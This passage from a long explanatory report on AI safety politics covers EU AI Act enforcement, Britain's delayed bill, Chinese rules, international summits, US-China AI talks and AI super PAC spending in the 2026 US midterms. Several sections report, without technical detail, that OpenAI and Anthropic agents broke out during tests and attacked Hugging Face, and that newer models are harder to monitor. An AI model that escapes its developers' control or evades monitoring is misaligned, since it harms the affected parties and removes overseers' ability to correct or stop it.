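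These obstacles favour whoever prefers the law as it stands. That has been the White House and much of the industry on federal safeguards, and the advocates and the states on preemption. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency throughout 2025 and 2026 but still could not override state laws. The 99–1 vote is a partial exception, because the moratorium was in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and it did not have one.

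The usual way to get a stalled measure through is to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass. Supporters of the chip controls chose the defence bill for this reason, and supporters of preemption have tried the same method.

Deadlock puts pressure on the companies as well, because more states can pass stricter laws while it lasts. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports compulsory audits, told AP that this pressure is one reason she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Companies might accept audits and incident reports in return for some preemption, though Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto. Waiting is also risky for advocates, because if the danger is growing as quickly as they think, they could keep every state law they have won and still have no one in government with a clear duty to stop a dangerous release.

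## How have advocates fared outside the United States?

Advocates have their strongest law in the European Union, where officials can order a company to take a dangerous model off the market. In 2024, Britain's governing party promised a law on the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced one. China has many binding AI rules, though few address catastrophic risk. International meetings have produced statements and a hotline, but no limits on any country or company.

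### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and Calder's planned run would use 20 times the EU figure. To sell its model in Europe, Calder would have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. It would also have to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

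A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies need not sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they obey the Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the riskiest models to:

- write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and not go ahead if it isn't;
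- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available;
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The second duty resembles the release bans that governors removed in California and New York. But the company itself defines what is acceptable, so Calder could set a high limit for its virus risk and wait to see whether the AI Office objected.

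### How the rules survived the drafting

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, covered uses of AI such as hiring and policing but had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the law to cover those models too. TIME later reported that OpenAI had told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. After ChatGPT drew attention to general-purpose models, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to impose duties on their developers.

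That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Two of them had promising developers to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The final deal kept binding duties, applied the strictest only to models above the threshold, and left most of the detail to the Code. Advocates had some influence on the Code too, since Yoshua Bengio was one of the experts who led its drafting.

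Companies had far more access to officials than civil society did. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission staff held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, repeats the count. But the duties on frontier models survived that year, so industry's greater access did not decide the outcome.

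Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to the journalist Joana Soares in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

### What the Omnibus delayed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed the Omnibus, a package of amendments that gave the companies part of what they wanted.

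The Omnibus took effect in July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Its ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026. The Omnibus left the duties on frontier models in force.

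People who worry about discrimination in hiring or policing therefore lost much more than those who worry about catastrophe, although the high-risk category also covers AI that runs critical infrastructure. The frontier duties probably survived because they cost most European companies nothing. A German manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI would gain from the delay, but it will never train a model with 10^25 operations.

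### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the frontier duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI's sales continued at their third-quarter 2026 rate for a full year, 3% would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. The AI Office also opened an anonymous channel for engineers and contractors to report developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

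So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first requests in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, gives the date as 24 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

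The attack on Hugging Face was a harder case for the Commission. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their agents' break-outs, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, writes Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

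The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the replies, and it has not fined anyone under these rules.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Future Society, CeSIA and other advocates have urged EU leaders to pay for staff who can verify what companies declare, such as their computing use and test results.

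The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply because the agents broke out during tests, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess the dangers of development as well as use. If the Commission loses the argument, its strongest powers would start only when a model goes on sale, too late for an accident like the one in 2026.

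The Commission also has to consider how Washington will react. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price", Soares reports. Advocates fear that such threats will make the Commission hold back. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety practices, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

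### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the government said in the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, that it would look for suitable legislation, but it listed no AI bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers later talked of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which meant more delay. An official update on AI policy on 7 September 2026 still listed no bill to regulate the most powerful models.

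ControlAI has tried to hold the government to its promise. Its staff email members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved parliaments, brief them individually and ask them to sign a public statement. It warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

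That is impressive for a small team, but even if all the signatories sat in Westminster, they would make up only about 7% of its members. The campaign also can't tell how many of them it persuaded and how many already agreed. Labour members risk little by signing, since the signatories ask for something their governing party has already promised, and a minister can agree with them and still not publish a bill.

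ControlAI has used the same method in Canada, where one employee assembled a cross-party group of members of Parliament and prompted hearings on superintelligence, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The government doesn't have to act on the hearings.

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights in Britain's Parliament called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Its main concern was severe risks to human rights. A broad bill might attract more support than one about extinction, but it would also give more industries a reason to oppose it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies and cannot stop a release.

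### China's rules

China began regulating generative AI before Europe did. Under rules in force since August 2023, AI services that are open to the public and could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and their output must uphold "core socialist values". Companies have had to label AI-made content since September 2025. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported.

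These rules constrain companies more than most Western laws do, but they mainly protect political control, social order and consumers. A test of what a chatbot writes about the Communist Party is unlikely to show whether the chatbot could help someone make a virus. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the advocates' concerns. Its second version, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is not legally binding.

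Some leading Chinese scientists want more safeguards. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, met Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in Beijing. The group proposed "red lines", things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Chinese leaders now use some of the same language. In October 2026 the country's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for AI to remain under human control and for globally applicable rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

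It is hard to know how much the scientists contributed to this, because the party makes policy in private and allows no independent campaigns to pressure it. The government also has another reason to talk about global rules, since it wants a larger role in writing them. A binding Chinese limit on dangerous models would be better evidence that China's leaders share the scientists' fears.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

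A series of summits that began as meetings about safety has gradually turned to other subjects.

| Summit | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that AI could do "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign |
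| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration, mostly about access to AI and its benefits |

At the Paris summit the American vice-president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". France used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. After the New Delhi summit, Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, observed that global policy circles thought it impolite to discuss very powerful AI, because many people saw "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Countries without frontier companies may care more about access to the technology than about restraining it.

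In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026. The call gave examples but left the choice of red lines to governments, which made it easier to sign but less useful as a basis for negotiation. By early December 2026 governments were not close to an agreement.

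The United Nations has at least let advocates comment, by inviting written submissions for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It received 1,534. CeSIA searched them for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, CeSIA's head concluded that fewer than 1% of the submissions explicitly raised existential risk.

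An exact search misses submissions that describe the danger in other words. A reader had an AI model check every submission and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. CeSIA's head replied that loss of control need not mean extinction. With another AI model, he reviewed 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had flagged for AI pursuing its own goals, and found that about nine described a threat to humanity's survival or its control of its future. The software may have missed some such submissions. If the other 44 in the reader's count raised such threats at the same rate, the total would be about 15, or 1%.

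His estimate therefore looks roughly right, but the 7% matters more for policy, because a government can support safeguards against loss of control without believing in extinction. More than 200 submissions also called for some kind of red lines, so the organisers of the 2025 call have plenty of potential allies, though many of them may want to forbid different things.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026, AP reported. The council can pass resolutions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The EU is still seeking a global pact through the G7, G20 and UN, and hopes the Democrats' victory in Congress will help, according to a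 Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

### What the United States and China agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue. Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the countries agreed to continue it and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that they scheduled the next round for 27 November.

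Bessent said the countries also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could be useful even without a treaty. But neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what happens after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the channel had existed in July, it would not have helped at first, because OpenAI did not yet know its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

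On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new promise is broader but less well documented. Neither promise covers a civilian company that loses control of a model.

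Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China objected but still held the meeting, so competition over chips has not ended the talks. The competition does limit what the talks can achieve. Bessent calls an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that believes this will find it hard to accept a limit that also applies to its own companies.

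### Where did the economic arguments work?

Fear of losing investment set back safeguards most in Britain, where it helped delay a bill the government had promised. In the EU, it nearly led to the removal of the frontier duties in 2023 and later delayed the high-risk rules, but the frontier duties survived both times.

Market size probably explains part of the difference. The EU has about 450 million people, and a developer that refused to follow its rules would lose a large share of its potential customers. Britain has about 69 million people and a government that depends on AI investment for growth, so a company's threat to go elsewhere is more convincing. The EU's advantage is limited because a company can delay releasing a model there, and European rules do little about a model that its developer uses only in California.

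Timing also mattered. EU legislators were already writing a large AI law when ChatGPT appeared, so advocates only had to get frontier models added to it. British advocates needed a new bill, and by the time the government might have written one, the United States had turned against regulation. That change now threatens enforcement of the EU law, too. The European Commission must decide whether to open formal cases against two of America's most valuable AI companies.

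## Did voters' worries or campaign money count for more?

AI companies can put pressure on officials in Brussels and London, but in the United States donors can also help choose those officials. In the 2026 midterm elections, two opposing networks of super PACs tried to influence AI regulation. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light national rules, and the other, Public First, wanted stricter ones.

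By Election Day, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The side that wanted safeguards was therefore not outspent, at least in this contest. Arab 48 (2026) reports that Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the campaign and that political groups had raised over $16 billion before the vote. The two AI networks together spent less than 1% of that total.

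### Who paid for the two networks?

Leading the Future copied its plan from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent about $200 million on pro-crypto candidates in both parties, and a major crypto bill later became law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to do the same for AI. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it.

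| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife; other technology investors | Anthropic; employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
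| Non-profit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Position on state AI laws | One national framework should replace the patchwork | Congress should not override them without stronger federal safeguards |

Their positions are closer than they look in the table. Leading the Future supported the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act, and Carson told CNBC that he could accept a federal law that overrode state laws if it was comprehensive enough. They mainly disagree about how much Congress should require of AI companies in return.

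Neither network is fully open about its money. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only about $50 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). The rest may have been pledges or money held by groups that file different reports.

Public First depends more on its non-profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Voters could look up the transfer but not the non-profit's donors, which is awkward for a group that campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

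Journalists often called the contest a proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies say they are independent of the networks, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). The known money linked to OpenAI came from the Brockmans personally. Anthropic gave as a company, though reports differ on how much and for what purpose.

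### Did Anthropic give $20 million or $40 million?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two equal donations, announced on 12 February and 21 July 2026. Reports of $20 million were correct until July. Scripps News reported that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic, but this seems to combine figures from different dates. Anthropic had given a quarter of the $80 million when the group announced that total at the end of June. The July donation raised the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40%.

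In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) both described the first donation as money for candidates. In July, Anthropic stated that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. The earlier mistake was understandable because Anthropic had not mentioned any restriction when it announced the donation, though it had written that the money would support public education and promote safeguards.

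The restriction may have made little practical difference. If a group had already planned to spend $20 million of its unrestricted money on education, a $20 million gift restricted to education would free that amount for elections. Nobody outside Public First can tell whether this happened. People at Anthropic also gave directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

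The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for an open seat in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the act than the governor would accept. He was not close to being the frontrunner then, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

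The network spent about $8 million against Bores, but not always on arguments about AI. One advertisement attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the US immigration enforcement agency. Anyone it persuaded was voting on immigration enforcement. Wright (2026) points out in *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* that a founder of Palantir was among the network's own backers. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its contract with the agency.

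Estimates of the spending for Bores vary. Bloomberg puts Public First's spending at $15 million, while HR NEWS puts it at about $13.2 million, based on federal filings. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million, but this includes other committees that favour AI safety. By any of these estimates, more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. But the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind another candidate, Micah Lasher. Including that money, outsiders spent about $18 million to defeat Bores or elect Lasher, so the two sides were fairly even.

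Lasher won on 23 June, leading Bores by 39.1% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted. The governor and the retiring congressman supported him, and observers had expected him to win. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and favoured a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told both groups of AI donors, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

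Bores lost by four points, so $8 million of attacks might have decided the race. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks the attacks helped Bores, telling Axios that he had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved. Weigel, who is not an advocate, also thought that becoming the industry's first enemy had helped the campaign. Neither of them separates the effect of the publicity from that of the $13 million or more that Public First spent on Bores, some of which it might not have spent if nobody had attacked him. Even if the attacks made Bores lose, the network got very little for its $8 million, because the winner supported much the same regulation.

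By the end of June, Public First Action had raised $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Its leaders attributed the donations to a backlash against industry spending, though the ten days began before the primary.

The backlash also reached Leading the Future's donors. The Brockmans had promised the network $50 million and paid half. At the end of September, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to pay the rest, calling it "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from staff. They had warned that the donations were damaging the company's reputation and could drive colleagues to Anthropic (Emarat Al Youm, 2026). Two weeks after Brockman's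 announcement, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

Brockman's withdrawal is the campaign's clearest case of pressure changing a donor's behaviour, and the pressure came from colleagues rather than voters. His withdrawal probably had little effect on the November results, because Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank in late October. It may matter more in 2028, when the network says it will spend again.

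### What the win rates leave out

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won (85%), as did 10 of the 17 that Public First backed (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when Bloomberg published those numbers, so its final rate could be from 81% to 90%, depending on how Bloomberg had counted them.

These rates do not show that Leading the Future had more influence. A donation's effect is the candidate's chance of winning with the money minus the chance without it. A candidate who already has a 98% chance can gain at most two percentage points. The next table shows two imaginary networks that choose candidates but spend nothing.

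| | Safe seats (98% chance each) | Close races (50% chance each) | Expected wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 36 | 12 | 41.3 of 48 | 86% |
| Network B | 4 | 13 | 10.4 of 17 | 61% |

Both come within about two points of the real results. The table shows that the choice of candidates could account for the whole difference between the networks, but it does not prove that the real networks had no effect, because the numbers of safe seats are invented.

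Other lobbies have similar records. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that of 185 candidates backed by pro-Israel groups, 169 (91%) won. However, the largest of these groups lost the race on which it had reportedly spent the most.

By the Intercept's count, the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores's race, and about $8.5 million on the general election by late October. Just 5% of their direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Leading the Future did badly in those races. Its most prominent losing candidate was Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future's Republican committee and a closely linked super PAC had spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked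 committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Those defeats are weak evidence that the money was useless, because Republicans lost competitive seats across the country. Several Republicans that Public First supported lost too.

The Intercept says the networks shifted away from the general election because they saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become. But Leading the Future had focused on primaries since the spring, reasoning that its money could be decisive in districts where one party nearly always wins. Public hostility may have made it more cautious, but its original plan would have produced much the same pattern of spending.

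### What did the money buy in the primaries?

Money could plausibly have changed the results of some primaries, because turnout is low and voters often know little about the candidates. By early July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of 26 decided primaries. Public First's had won 10 of 11, and Bores was the only one to lose. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that most of the candidates these groups support are incumbents, who usually win anyway.

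Public First's best claim to have decided a race is in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee. The Intercept's *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections*, an appeal for donations, says that she beat a progressive challenger by just over 1,000 votes and that the AI money "almost surely decided the race". That is quite likely with so small a margin, but the same is true of almost anything else that helped her. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her seat was useful to advocates.

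In Montana, the Republican Al Olszewski lost a primary by 30 points after a committee linked to Leading the Future spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent, Aaron Flint. "I got crushed," Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times. He blamed the money, but Trump had also endorsed Flint, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Flint then lost in November, after Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC supported by technology workers, spent more than $1 million against him.

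Helping a candidate win does not guarantee that candidate's vote. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a Californian Democrat, took a position closer to Leading the Future's, stressing innovation and competitiveness, but he may well have held it before the group helped him.

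### What were voters worried about?

Most Americans distrust AI and want rules for it. It is less clear how much they care about those rules compared with other issues. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Poll and date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 adults | Does AI threaten humanity's future? | 61% yes, 22% no |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop faster |
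| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 adults | Are you concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% yes |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes |
| Blue Rose Research, published by June 2026 | More than 6,000 people | How important is each of 39 issues? | AI came 29th |
| Data for Progress, autumn 2026 | More than 3,000 likely voters | Would support from AI super PACs change your view of a candidate? | About three-quarters less likely to back the candidate |
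| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Will AI do society more harm than good? | Two-thirds more harm |

The Gallup question is one of the fairer tests of support for rules because it includes a drawback, slower development. But that drawback is vague, and people might answer differently if it meant waiting longer for a particular medicine. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so some of the 80% may have been thinking mainly about their personal information.

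Blue Rose's result is a better guide to voters' priorities than November's exit polling, because ranking issues forces people to choose between them. Blue Rose found that AI had risen faster than any other issue, but 28 of the 39 issues still mattered more to voters. In the exit polling, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. AI may well have become more important in the months between the two polls, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. But the questions also differed, and someone asked about a single issue can call it a major factor and say the same of inflation, healthcare and several others.

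The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, which also makes it hard to read as support for safeguards against catastrophe. Voters blamed AI for higher electricity bills and feared for their jobs, according to Birnbaum and Allison in *Data centres to deepfakes*. A person with those worries might answer "more harm than good" without having thought about extinction. The 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that many people agree that the larger danger exists when a pollster mentions it, but that is weaker evidence of concern than if they raised it themselves or voted on it.

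Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but it is hard to know how much the issue of AI contributed. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, point to candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republicans. Many commentators instead attributed the party's victory to the war with Iran and the price of fuel. Nearly every Democrat did well that year, so a candidate who attacked data centres might also have won by campaigning on something else.

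### Do warnings of extinction distract from other harms?

Many critics of the movement share Timnit Gebru's complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms such as discrimination. If the complaint were right, advocates would be competing with people who worry about jobs or bias for limited public attention.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

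Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Gebru's complaint, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand, and the sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects.

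It does not rule out distraction in newspapers or Congress. People can read a few headlines in a minute and worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space, and Congress may have time for only one AI bill. The experiments also measured concern rather than votes, donations or calls to a representative.

For a campaign, the more useful finding may be that people were already more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This gives a candidate who wants safeguards against catastrophe a reason to talk about children, jobs and electricity instead, and many did. Doing so may win the election, but it leaves the candidate with a weaker mandate for testing frontier models than for controlling data centres.

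### The votes against data centres

On Election Day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centre development, according to Bloomberg. These votes are stronger evidence of public feeling than a poll, because voters were choosing a policy for their own town and might have had to give up tax revenue or construction jobs. But the cities are not a representative sample, since opposition is likely to be strong already in places that hold such votes, and Bloomberg's figure excludes any cities that voted against restrictions.

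Opposition to data centres did not always win elections. In a Republican primary in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make an enormous planned data centre a central issue against Representative Blake Moore. Moore won without opposing the project. He stressed its importance to national security and asked that local people have a say over its water use.

Local restrictions have both benefits and drawbacks for advocates of safeguards. They could slow the growth of computing power, which investors evidently fear, and no federal bill has done as much. But they apply equally to a data centre that runs harmless office software and one that trains Calder's dangerous model. They don't require anyone to test a model, report an incident or protect the model from theft. A company can also build in the next county, or abroad. If politicians conclude that voters want cheaper electricity and quieter buildings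 from AI policy, they could satisfy most of the anger without addressing catastrophic risk.

### Whom do lawmakers fear?

Neither network needed to win many elections to have influence. Kovacevich thinks both were partly sending politicians a signal. Leading the Future wanted them to know it would oppose them if they wrote strict AI laws without involving the industry, and Public First wanted them to know they would have help.

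The races so far give legislators little reason to fear that writing an AI safety bill will end their careers. Bores lost, but other legislators who had written or sponsored AI safety laws won. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado are going to Congress, both with help from Public First. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, won a race for the state Senate after criticising AI super PACs. However, four politicians are too few to establish a pattern, and Wiener was running in San Francisco, where a Democrat was bound to win.

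Politicians may now fear voters more than donors. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden who works for a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters". He would like that to be true, but what Donalds and McAdams did supports his claim. Both had money from a network that wanted light regulation, yet they said publicly that they wanted more regulation.

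However, public statements are easier to influence than the text of a bill. Donors can follow a bill through every committee and ask for a small change in a definition that most voters will never hear about. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate. His side can therefore fail to persuade the public and still keep the law it prefers. The voters who ranked AI 29th on their list of concerns would have to care enough about it to notice.
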